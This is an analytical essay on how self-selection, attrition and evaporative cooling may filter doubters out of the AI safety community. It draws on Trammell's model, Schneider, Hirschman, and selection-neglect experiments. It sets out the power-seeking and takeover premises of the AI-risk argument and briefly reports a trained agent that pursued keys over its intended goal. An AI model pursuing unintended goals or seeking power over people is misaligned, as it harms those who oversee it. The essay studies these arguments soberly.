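# Who becomes an insider critic of AI risk arguments: self-selection, departures, and what former members add

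## The AI safety community, its critics, and three points where objections can be lost

The AI safety community consists of people who work on, fund or regularly discuss ways to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. It took shape in the early 2000s around a few writers and philosophers. Today it has research institutes, training programs, donors and web forums, and many of its members work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Members of the community often disagree about how soon the danger will come, how large it is and what to do about it.

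Almost all of them also chose to be there. People rarely spend a career on a danger they think is imaginary, and some who come to think it is imaginary leave. The first effect is self-selection, in which people sort themselves into a group by traits or beliefs they already have. The second is attrition, the loss of members over time, which shifts a group's mix of views if doubters leave at a higher rate than believers. Together they could produce a community whose internal critics accept most of what outsiders reject. It is hard to establish whether this has happened in AI safety, and how badly, because the direct evidence is thin. Much of it concerns effective altruism, a neighboring movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

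### The basic case in five premises

Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI come in many versions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke what he took to be the core argument into six premises. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, covered similar ground in three steps before listing the holes she saw in them. Five premises are enough to locate most objections:

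1. Capability: developers will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and will have strong incentives to do so.
2. Goals: these systems will make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals of their own.
3. Misalignment: it will be much harder to build systems whose goals people could live with than systems that merely look good enough to deploy.
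4. Power-seeking: some systems with bad goals will try to gain and keep power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. Catastrophe: these attempts will succeed to the point where humanity permanently loses control of its future, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the conclusion. If someone assigns 80% to each of the five premises listed above, the conclusion has a probability of about 33%. If they lower just one premise to 5%, that falls to about 2%. So a person can agree with nearly all of the argument and still think the danger is small. Carlsmith's own estimate for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had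 raised it above 10%.

### Who belongs

The size of the community depends on who is counted. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, about 600 were in technical research and the rest in areas such as governance and advocacy. One commenter thought the count missed dozens of organizations. It also leaves out donors, students and forum regulars, who take part in the arguments too.

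Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes where people in AI safety work and how closely they live together. Some work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and others at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, whose donors very often have strong ties to effective altruism. The best-known donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalists, a movement devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, treats these overlapping groups as a single "epistemic community", one whose members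 share values and methods of producing knowledge.

The AI safety and effective altruism communities overlap, but they are not the same group. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (people trying to make AI systems' goals compatible with human values) and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but wrongly predicted that other effective altruists would rank AI risk highest. Both samples were volunteers who answered posts on the two communities' forums, so the figures describe only the forum readers who chose to respond.

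### Leaving effective altruism is not leaving AI safety

MacAskill (2025), one of the founders of effective altruism, observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions and that its campus groups were often displacing effective altruist ones. He reported meeting people deep in AI safety who regard effective altruism as a legacy movement that can fade away without much loss. Someone with that view can stop identifying as an effective altruist without changing any opinion about AI. Many never shared the movement's wider beliefs. A participant in the forum discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* remarked that plenty of AI safety people inside effective altruism do not accept its principle of neutrality between causes and simply worry about a near-term threat.

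*You can just leave EA* is by someone who left effective altruism to pursue PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. This person remains in the AI safety community and wants it to go further. *Why I'm leaving* gives a different reason for quitting, the growing weight of speculative expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of a possible benefit by its probability and can make very unlikely outcomes dominate a decision. That complaint is relevant to the case for AI risk but contradicts none of the five premises. If AE Studio's respondents are at all typical, some people who quit effective altruism never ranked AI risk very high, so AI safety loses little when they leave. Any count of departures from effective altruism combines all these cases.

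### Who objects, and to what

An insider critic is a current member of the AI safety community who publicly disputes some part of its case. Grace, for example, wrote her list for people already familiar with the arguments, while preparing pages on them for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. A former member worked or regularly took part in the community and has, by their own account, left it. A lapsed sympathizer once accepted the case without belonging to the community, but no longer accepts it. An outside critic never accepted the case or belonged to the community. Many researchers in what Ahmed and colleagues call the "AI ethics" community, who emphasize documented present-day harms of AI, are outside critics.

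What these people object to matters as much as where they stand. An objection to a premise denies a step that the case needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the fourth premise. He grants that power would help with many goals but argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue it, since agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the others for one. Money would serve many of his own aims, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Nor is it enough for an agent to seek some power. The case requires an agent that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it.

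Defenders of the premise reply that training can instill goals nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and when there were many keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples rely on very simple systems. He adds that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave sound moral reasons against infecting everyone with tumors to speed up a cancer cure. This point is weaker than the bank robbery example because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is little evidence of how a capable agent would act.

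In an objection of degree, the critic accepts the case but gives it a lower probability or a later date. MacAskill devotes much of his work to the arrival of advanced AI, and he mentions people who put the risk of an AI takeover much higher than he does. His kind of disagreement isn't sharply separated from Thorstad's, as the multiplication above shows, because someone who gives the power-seeking premise a 5% probability has for most purposes denied it.

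Some critics accept the danger but object to the field's strategy for addressing it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults the field for trusting a small group of very clever people to solve the problem out of public view and argues that this left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill.

People who think the field has chosen the wrong tactics have good reason to stay in the community and push for better ones. One would expect people who think AI systems will not seek power to stay less often, because they have much less to do there. Grace is an exception who stayed despite doubting the second and third premises. She questioned whether economic pressure favors systems that pursue a goal single-mindedly over ones that just do a job well, and whether rule by an AI whose values differ slightly from human ones would be any worse than rule by other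 humans, whose values differ too.

### Three points of loss

Here, an objection is lost when it drops out of the community's own discussion, even if philosophy journals still discuss it.

The largest number of objections may be lost before people join the community. People who read an essay on AI risk, find a premise implausible and go back to other work seldom write a post explaining why. Until recently, this was the normal response among academics. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most of them had written the field off as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward a religious recruiter. If people give up at different steps of a long argument, nearly all of those who hear it to the end will believe it, whether or not it is true.

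Not everyone outside the AI safety community chose to stay out. Applications to MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Joining the AI Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, admitted that it is much easier to take someone he already knows. Such selection need not test applicants' beliefs, but it favors people already close to the community. However, the growth in applications may also draw people with fewer settled views into the field.

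Other doubters join and then leave. *Why I'm leaving* is a farewell post that calls its writer's departure a negligible loss to the forum, but many people who drift away probably write nothing. Departures distort the discussion only if doubters leave at a higher rate than believers, though, and people also change jobs for money, family or boredom.

The remaining doubters stay and say nothing. *You can just leave EA*, written by a former employee of Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism, says that the wish to please Open Philanthropy was a huge concern there and clouded the writer's own thinking. This is one person's memory, and that person is now at odds with the movement, but the incentive is plausible when so much of a field's money comes from so few donors.

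Some people who stay silent about AI risk are worried rather than skeptical. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides the community into two camps. Both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but only one signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper describes an employee at a leading AI company who would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. The pressure to stay silent inside the companies may well be strongest for the most worried employees, so a reader who corrects only for missing skeptics would correct too far toward skepticism.

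AE Studio's survey gives a rough idea of how unspoken disagreement affects a group. In 2024, alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do most of what people can), within five years, and they believed that their colleagues generally did. Although those forecasts are probably out of date, the survey still shows that people can hold a common opinion and think it is a minority one. Researchers keeping their views to themselves would produce that pattern, but so would a few outspoken colleagues who expected AGI soon.

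### What a lively debate is worth

Some parts of the case for catastrophic risk have been tested rigorously, and a newcomer who reads the long, courteous and often very good arguments on LessWrong may conclude that all of it has. But if the people arguing all accept the fourth premise, that AI systems will seek power, and differ only over whether this happens in five years or twenty and whether governments or companies should respond, their debate tests the dates and the tactics but not that premise. Treating it as a test of the whole case would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a population by those who remain in view.

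Openness about weaknesses does not replace outside checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person is very little evidence, and given Navaie's margin of error, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. The papers also concern technical methods, not the five premises. Still, the pilot shows that papers can be candid about their limitations without citing any independent test, so candor alone doesn't show that a claim has been tested.

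A filtered group can still be right. People become seismologists because they think earthquakes are worth studying, and that is no reason to doubt that earthquakes matter. Filtering makes the group's agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the arguments and observations behind the premises, which a reader can examine directly. Leaving the group or never joining it doesn't make a doubter right either. Some people turned away because they had found a real flaw, and others because the idea sounded like science fiction.

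## Theory: how a group of believers can form whether or not the claim is true

When people turn away from an argument, for whatever reason, the audience that remains is more unanimous. The economist Philip Trammell described how far this can go in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which Noosphere89 (2025) later quoted on LessWrong. He was writing about uncommon beliefs in general, and his examples included the beliefs that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and that Sikhism is true.

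### Listening in rounds

In Trammell's account, someone who meets such a claim first hears one round of arguments for it. How compelling the arguments seem depends on their true strength plus a random error, which averages zero over all listeners. People who find the arguments too weak stop there. The others say what still bothers them, an advocate or a search engine replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers. But the later arguments reached only people who had found the earlier ones compelling enough to keep listening. Trammell thought most people in a random sample would be unpersuaded if they had to hear all the arguments.

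The random error matters because it averages zero among all listeners but is positive on average among those who continue. Suppose an argument's true strength is 4 on a scale of ten, and people keep listening only if they rate it at least 5. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of listeners will overrate the argument enough to continue, and their average rating will be 6.3. After five such rounds, about 3 people in 1,000 would remain. An audience of a million would therefore yield about 2,800 believers, even though every step in the argument fell below the threshold. That is more than twice the estimated size of the AI safety field, so the field's size alone is no evidence that the case behind it is strong.

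The filter also works when most listeners accept each premise. Suppose 1,000 people start on a case with five premises, as many as in the basic case for AI risk, and 70% (an invented figure) of those who hear each premise accept it.

| Premise | Hear it | Accept it | Reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
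| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

The 168 people left at the end accept all five premises. They can correctly say that 70% of those who heard the whole argument believe it, although only 17% of the original audience do. They can also answer any skeptic by saying that most people who considered the premise she rejected accepted it. Trammell called this an "extremely secure-feeling position", and people can reach it just as easily when the claim is false.

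The later premises also look less controversial than they are. In this example, each of the five would draw 300 objections if all 1,000 people considered it. The first does, but the fifth draws only 72, because most of the people who would have objected to it had already dropped out. In the case for AI risk, someone who thinks computers will never have goals of their own has little reason to work out whether people could defeat one that did.

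If 90% of hearers accept each premise, 590 people remain. They are as unanimous as the 168, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by polling the believers. The share of the audience that left would distinguish them, since it is 41% in this case and 83% in the earlier one. Hardly anyone records that share for an argument that spreads through essays and conversations.

Even a high acceptance rate should be interpreted carefully, because a person can keep listening without being convinced. She might read on because each premise seems 70% likely, given the ones before it. If she multiplied those probabilities, as Carlsmith did, she would give the conclusion only a 17% chance. A community that treats each premise as settled once its members have moved on to the next will end up more confident than their own judgments of the premises justify.

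Real readers don't take premises in strict order. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, suggested that people engage with all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the whole thing rather than with one step. He thought this made little difference, and he is right as far as the believers' unanimity goes. But it matters to anyone collecting the missing objections, because a person who got fed up with the whole argument may have no particular premise to name.

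A writer called 1a3orn gave a more sinister version in a Twitter exchange that Noosphere89 reproduced in the comments. 1a3orn compared the process to an advance-fee scam, whose implausible opening message drives off everyone who would have seen through the scam later. A movement with a bad early step would likewise meet fewer objections to its later steps. An abrasive leader would also reduce objections, because fewer critics would bother to read him. Noosphere89 replied that the original post had assumed people on LessWrong were trying to get at the truth. 1a3orn answered that nobody has to intend any of this, since belief systems that repel critics early are better at surviving.

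The arithmetic supports only part of the comparison. If 20% of the audience accept the first premise instead of 70%, the other four premises draw 152 objections instead of 532, so fewer people are left to find a flaw. But the number of believers falls in the same proportion, from 168 to 48, and 30% of the remaining audience still reject each later premise. A bad first premise leaves a more credulous audience only if the people who accept it are also more likely to accept the rest.

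### How the mix of objections changes

Complete unanimity is an extreme case. The AI safety community contains some people who doubt a premise, as Grace does, and the same kind of arithmetic shows how rare they can become. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 300 of the 1,000 people who hear the case deny one of its premises. Of these 300, 10% join the community, and half of those who join stay. Of the other 700, 40% join, and 80% of those stay.

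| Group | People | Deny a premise | Share who deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who heard the case | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Never joined | 690 | 270 | 39% |
| Joined | 310 | 30 | 9.7% |
| Joined and stayed | 239 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Joined and left | 71 | 15 | 21% |

Most of the fall in the deniers' share happens when people join, taking it from 30% to 9.7%. Departures then reduce it to 6.3%. These results depend only on the ratios between the two groups' rates, with deniers a quarter as likely as others to join and five-eighths as likely to stay. Silence has the same kind of effect as departure. If the remaining deniers spoke up half as often as everyone else, they would supply only 3.2% of the voices in the community's debates.

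Former members are useful to ask because they are more than three times as likely as current members to deny a premise. They are still less likely to do so than the original audience, because they went through the same selection as current members when they joined, and nearly four in five of them left for reasons other than denying a premise. There are also few of them. Of the 300 people who deny a premise, 15 are former members, 15 are current members and 270 never joined. At these rates, someone who listened to every insider critic and every former member would hear from only a tenth of the people who deny a premise.

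Anyone who knew the rates of joining and staying could work out the makeup of the original audience from the people who remain. A denier had a 5% chance of both joining and staying, so each of the 15 who remain represents 20 deniers in the original audience. The others had a 32% chance, so each of the 224 who remain represents 3.125 people. The original audience therefore had 300 deniers and 700 others. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting and use it to correct surveys in which some kinds of people respond less often than others.

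The method fails when no denier is left inside, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. It becomes unreliable well before that. If only 1% of the deniers joined and 10% of those stayed, the community would contain no deniers about three times in four, and the estimate for the whole audience would then be zero. If a single denier remained, she would be counted as 1,000 people, and the estimate would be more than three times too high.

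Nobody knows these rates for AI safety. Finding out how often doubters join would require a list of people who heard the case, including those who soon forgot it. A wrong guess could greatly distort the estimate. An analyst who assumed that deniers had a 10% chance of joining and staying, when they really had 5%, would estimate 150 deniers instead of 300.

Weighting also corrects only the number of people who hold a view, not the reasons they hold it. If everyone who thinks AI systems will remain mere tools has left, and the remaining deniers all doubt that an AI could win a conflict with humanity, weighting would restore the right number of deniers but assign the missing ones an objection they never held. Better estimates of the rates wouldn't fix this, because the only way to learn what the missing people think is to ask them.

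### Admissions, complaints and departures

Trammell's listeners sort themselves, but organizations also choose their members. Benjamin Schneider, an organizational psychologist, combined both processes in the attraction-selection-attrition model he set out in *The People Make the Place* (1987). In his model, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations pick the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the members grow more alike over time. Schneider warned that an organization can become so uniform that it fails to adapt when its circumstances change.

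His model splits joining into two steps, applying and being accepted. The joining rates of 10% and 40% could arise if 20% of deniers and 50% of the others apply, and organizations then accept half of the deniers who apply and 80% of the others. Deniers would already make up only 14.6% of applicants before any organization made a decision. A training program that tried to fix the problem by ignoring applicants' beliefs would therefore still admit a group whose share of deniers was less than half that of the original audience.

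Schneider wrote about workplaces and broad traits such as personality and values. Doubt about a single premise may have less effect on how well someone fits in at work. A programmer at an AI safety nonprofit might like the job and the colleagues but think the argument that AI will seek power is weak. That person's doubts would then remain in the community, at least in private.

Members who are unhappy with an organization can also complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways managers learn that something is wrong. One is exit, when customers stop buying or members leave. The other is voice, when they express their dissatisfaction to management or to anyone who cares to listen. Hirschman's *Exit and voice* (2008) points out that the two are compatible, and a former member who publishes a critique of the community uses both.

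Hirschman used the Nigerian railways, which performed poorly in competition with trucks, as an example of how exit can fail as a warning. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he concluded that the customers most likely to complain, businesses with cargo to ship, had quickly switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidized the railways, so their managers did not much mind the lost revenue. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* discusses his similar example of public schools, which may deteriorate further if the parents who are most articulate and most sensitive to quality move their children elsewhere.

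An AI safety nonprofit resembles the railway in one respect. Its money comes from a few donors, so when a doubter leaves, it loses a worker but no income. Applications to the field are rising quickly, so it can probably replace the worker. Its managers may learn very little from the departure unless they ask why the worker left.

The relative difficulty of exit and voice also helps to explain who writes criticism. In a later essay for the Milbank Memorial Fund, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where people feel loyalty, and voice as requiring time and effort. A reader can close an essay on AI risk in a moment, whereas a serious rebuttal might take weeks. Someone whose friends and career are in the community has more to lose by leaving and more reason to argue. One would therefore expect the most developed criticism to come from people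 with ties to the community, even if outsiders had the best objections.

Hirschman's scheme fits critics who want the AI safety community to change its strategy better than those who decide that one of its premises is false. He was concerned with organizations whose performance declines, and someone who rejects a premise may have seen no decline. Voice also makes less sense for that person, because the community's leaders cannot meet the complaint without giving up their purpose. Encyclopedia.com's article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* criticizes the scheme for leaving out other responses to decline and for treating loyalty mostly as a brake on exit and voice. A doubter who stays and keeps quiet would be hard to distinguish from a loyal member.

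In the examples so far, departures have no effect on the members who remain. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses how they might. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms escape. Each escaping atom carries off more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. Yudkowsky thought something similar happens to a group after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The more skeptical members leave first, and the average conviction of the group rises.

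The usual explanation for increased fervor after a shock was cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot bear to admit a mistake, so they believe more strongly. In evaporative cooling, the group's average confidence rises because the least confident members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine five members who are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% sure of a claim, and that anyone more than 12 points below the average leaves. The average is 70%, so the member at 50% leaves. That raises the average to 75%, so the member at 60% is now 15 points below it and leaves too. The remaining three average 80%, and nobody else leaves.

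Departures may also change minds. When Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden became known, many of her followers left with him for a less strict version of her philosophy. Yudkowsky supposed that those who stayed included her firmest believers and perhaps some undecided followers, who then heard only one side. His account adds to Trammell's filter that one departure can provoke the next, and that a wavering member can become a believer because the people who shared those doubts have left.

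His evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and not all of them fit his theory. One is from *When Prophecy Fails*, a study of a flying-saucer cult in which one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, though later researchers have disputed the book's general conclusions. Another is about a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, where a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit. The list moved to the left, but nothing suggests that the libertarians were its moderates. In AI safety, too, a shock might drive out the most alarmed members instead of the most doubtful ones, depending on the shock. In the comments, Patri Friedman guessed that evaporative cooling was real but weaker than cognitive dissonance, and the essay contains no measurements that could test his guess.

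*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* recommends tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once a group ejects its oddest member, someone else becomes the oddest. Yudkowsky suggested that even a person who disagrees with everything can be useful, since milder critics look reasonable beside him. A commenter, Psy-Kosh, suspected that a lone dissenter like this has the opposite effect, because others might hide their doubts to avoid resembling him, and that a group would do better to have several. If Psy-Kosh is right, a community can have a famous insider critic and still discourage criticism.

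Excluding people also has benefits. Yudkowsky cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a science makes real progress only when its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders and take a body of technical knowledge for granted. A commenter, denis_bider, concluded that a group without dissenters moves faster, which is good only if the group is right.

### Replies to the theory

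Believers often think that people who dropped out simply misunderstood the arguments. Raemon, commenting on Noosphere89's post, described holding back at first because the arguments for AI risk were complicated and clever people might have made them persuasive even if they were false. Four years of reading critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, helped change that. The critics didn't seem to understand or address the main points, so Raemon began to take their opinions less seriously.

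Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim but thought it could only be weak evidence, because selection effects are strong and very hard to remove. Trammell's model gives a reason to agree. People who stop at the first premise haven't heard the reply to their objection and have no reason to spend months improving it, so most of their criticism will be poor whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a reader would find mostly bad criticism 90% of the time if the claim were true and 70% if it were false. Finding it should then raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 56%.

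People who accept the case can misunderstand it too. A reader who accepts that AI systems will seek power because he pictures them as film villains understands the argument no better than someone who rejects it for the same reason. Correcting the misunderstanding and seeing whether the doubters change their minds would be more informative, and researchers have run experiments that come close to this.

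Raemon also thought that some newer critics had engaged with most of the real points. Raemon found none of their cases that AI is not extremely risky convincing, but thought some had offered perspectives that might change what people should do about the problem. So the criticism that an attentive insider now finds worth reading is mostly about strategy. Raemon takes this as a sign that the case for AI risk holds up, but the filter would produce the same result if the people with the best objections to the premises had gone elsewhere.

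The five-premise example unrealistically treats a person's judgments as independent, so that someone who accepts one premise is no more likely than anyone else to accept the next. Trust in the speaker or a taste for big ideas will affect all five judgments. Suppose half of the audience is receptive and accepts each premise 95% of the time, while the other half is resistant and does so 45% of the time. The first premise is still accepted by 70% of the audience, but 396 people now accept all five instead of 168. Among those still listening at each premise, the acceptance rate rises from 70% to 79%, 86%, 90% and 93%.

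The premises in this version are all equally strong. Fewer listeners reject the later ones only because the resistant listeners have already left. Dropout rates are therefore a less reliable guide to a premise's strength than the simpler example suggested, since a premise that hardly anyone rejects may just come late in the argument. This is also the version where 1a3orn's comparison with a scam works, because a bad opening would drive the resistant listeners away even faster.

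People can also make the same mistake for the same reason. If most believers learned the case from the same few essays, a flaw in those essays would mislead all of those believers, and a thousand of them would be little better evidence for the case than one. Thousands of people may also have rejected the case because of the same films, and then a high dropout rate would be weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

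In this version, about 98% of those who reach the end come from the receptive half. They might be receptive because they are gullible, or because they are better than other people at following a difficult argument, in which case the filter has selected the people whose judgment is worth most. The percentage is the same either way. Noosphere89 argued that in a field where a few exceptional people account for most of the progress, a small group that believes something extreme may be right while everyone else fails to follow, and that outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish that group from one fooled by a selection effect.

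How seriously to take this reply depends on the subject. A speaker quoted in Noosphere89's post observed that others would eventually have discovered general relativity from overwhelming data, but after Einstein. In theoretical physics and pure mathematics, few people can see the answer early and with little evidence. The same speaker thought that cognitive ability helps in machine learning too, but matters less because the field depends more on experiment and engineering. Parts of the case for AI risk are closer to physics, because they concern systems that nobody has built yet and rest more on argument than data. But physicists knew that Einstein had seen further than they had because they could test his predictions. If members of the AI safety community predicted the pace of AI progress better than other people did, that would be a reason to trust them on the capability premise. It would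 be a weaker reason to trust them on power-seeking, because someone who forecasts AI capabilities well can still misjudge what goals AI systems will have.

A reader can avoid much of this by ignoring who believes what and judging the arguments directly. This works well for some steps, such as those that rest on an experiment, because another laboratory can repeat the experiment whatever its staff think about AI risk. But Trammell was most worried about a long, fuzzy inference in which each step merely seems plausible. The reader then has to rely on her own sense of what is plausible, the same error-prone judgment that sorted everyone else. She may also have reached the last step only because she happened to overrate the earlier ones.

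She can also judge only the arguments that somebody has written down. Supporters of the case have spent years developing it and answering the common objections, while many of the people who might have improved those objections worked on other things. A rough objection that looks weak beside a polished reply might have held up better with the same effort behind it. Most would probably still have failed, as most ideas do on closer inspection, and after some two decades of public argument, someone would probably have found an easy refutation. One that takes months or years to write could more easily be missing, because somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary would have to spend that time writing about it. Academic philosophers such as Thorstad can do that as part of their jobs, but few other skeptics have an employer who would pay for it.

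## Controlled experiments: do people allow for missing doubters, and does exposure to the arguments persuade them?

The filters that Trammell and Yudkowsky described would not mislead anyone who allowed for the people filtered out. Economists have tested whether people make such allowances, using numbers and investments instead of opinions so that there is a correct answer. The usual mistake, which they call selection neglect, is to treat a filtered sample as if it were a full one. Other researchers have paid skeptical forecasters to spend weeks on the case for AI risk, to see what happens when doubters keep listening.

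### A guessing game with missing numbers

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran an experiment at the University of Bonn. Each participant had to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. She saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her more of the numbers, following a rule she knew. If she had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added low ones only if fewer than three of the remaining numbers were high. If she had guessed "below", it did the reverse. She then gave her estimate.

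In one round the first number was 150, which suggested guessing "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130, but two are missing, and both must be below 100 because otherwise the computer would have shown them. Each missing number is therefore 50, 70 or 90, which averages 70. Counting both as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which was exactly right in this round.

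The median answer was 120, halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and its median answer was 110. So people could do the averaging and went wrong only when numbers were missing from the screen. The top prize was €18, and an estimate more than about 9.5 points off earned nothing. Over all eight rounds, the estimates were worth an average of €6.33 when numbers were missing and €10.32 when none were.

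Enke scored each answer on a scale from 0, for fully allowing for the missing numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. The 74 people who played this version averaged 0.49, but few consistently made half the correction. Of the 224 people who played this version or one of two variants, about a third came closest to using the correct method, and nearly a quarter came closest to averaging the numbers on the screen. Many of the others changed their approach from round to round. Among those who answered consistently, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all.

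Six extra practice rounds, with the true average revealed after each, did not reduce people's neglect of the missing numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Easier arithmetic also helped. In another set of games, every missing high-round number was a 70, and people were more likely to forget it when the visible numbers were awkward ones such as 104 and 148 than when they were all 130. Nearly 80% of participants could work out the average of the high or low numbers when Enke asked them directly. Most people therefore knew how to make the correction, but many failed to make it because the missing numbers never came to mind.

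In the previous section's invented community, people who denied a premise made up 30% of the original audience but 6.3% of the remaining members. A member who ignored selection completely would estimate the original share at 6.3%. A member with neglect of 0.5 would estimate it at about 18%.

Real members have a harder task than Enke's participants, who knew the rule and could count the missing numbers. A participant who remembered a missing number could also work out roughly what it was, which is much harder to do with a missing objection. However, forum members have years to think, compared with less than a minute per round for Enke's participants, and have read posts about selection effects, which work like Enke's hint.

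Disagreement may not remind people of the missing information either. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had worked from the same selected information, and the participants mostly kept their own estimates.

### Learning from other people's choices

In AI safety, the filtering comes from people's own decisions rather than from a computer, as it did in the Bonn experiment. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, studied a closer parallel, an investment game in which players could learn from the results of other people's investments. A project that everyone turned down had no result to learn from. Players relied heavily on the results they could see and became too optimistic, even though, as Barron and colleagues stressed, they had full information about how those results arose.

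The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Suppose half of all projects would succeed. If other people invest at random, half of the visible projects succeed, and a newcomer who studies them estimates the success rate correctly. If they are good at choosing projects, perhaps 80% of the visible ones succeed, and a newcomer who forgets about the rejected projects will expect a randomly picked project to have an 80% chance too.

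Something similar could happen to a student who asks people in AI safety whether studying the arguments convinced them. The better people are at sensing early on whether the arguments will persuade them, the less the student can predict their own reaction from the answers of those who kept studying.

The bias was milder when the players' information was more alike. That makes sense, because people who see the same thing about a project tend to accept or reject it together, and the projects they accept are more representative of others that look the same. Readers of an essay on AI risk share the text but have very different backgrounds, so sharing it probably does little to reduce the bias.

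Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, gave participants all the data they needed to correct for selection, but the data came from choices that depended partly on things participants couldn't observe. Almost nobody made the best correction, but they found that simple rules of thumb allowed for part of the selection and reduced the damage. The share of people who fully correct seems to depend heavily on the task, since it was about a third in Enke's game and almost zero here.

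None of these experiments was about AI, and no participant's friendships or career depended on the answer. They do show that selection neglect is common among people who are trying to be accurate and have money at stake. Selection neglect should affect skeptics too. A professor whose colleagues all think AI risk is silly also sees a filtered sample, and may forget the people who took the arguments seriously enough to change fields.

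### Paying skeptics to keep listening

Nobody has tested the case for AI risk as Trammell imagined, by having a random sample of people hear all the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, has run two related projects.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with superforecasters, generalists who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants forecast a long list of risks, discussed them, and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

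The disagreement was largest over AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The tournament's experts were not a neutral sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

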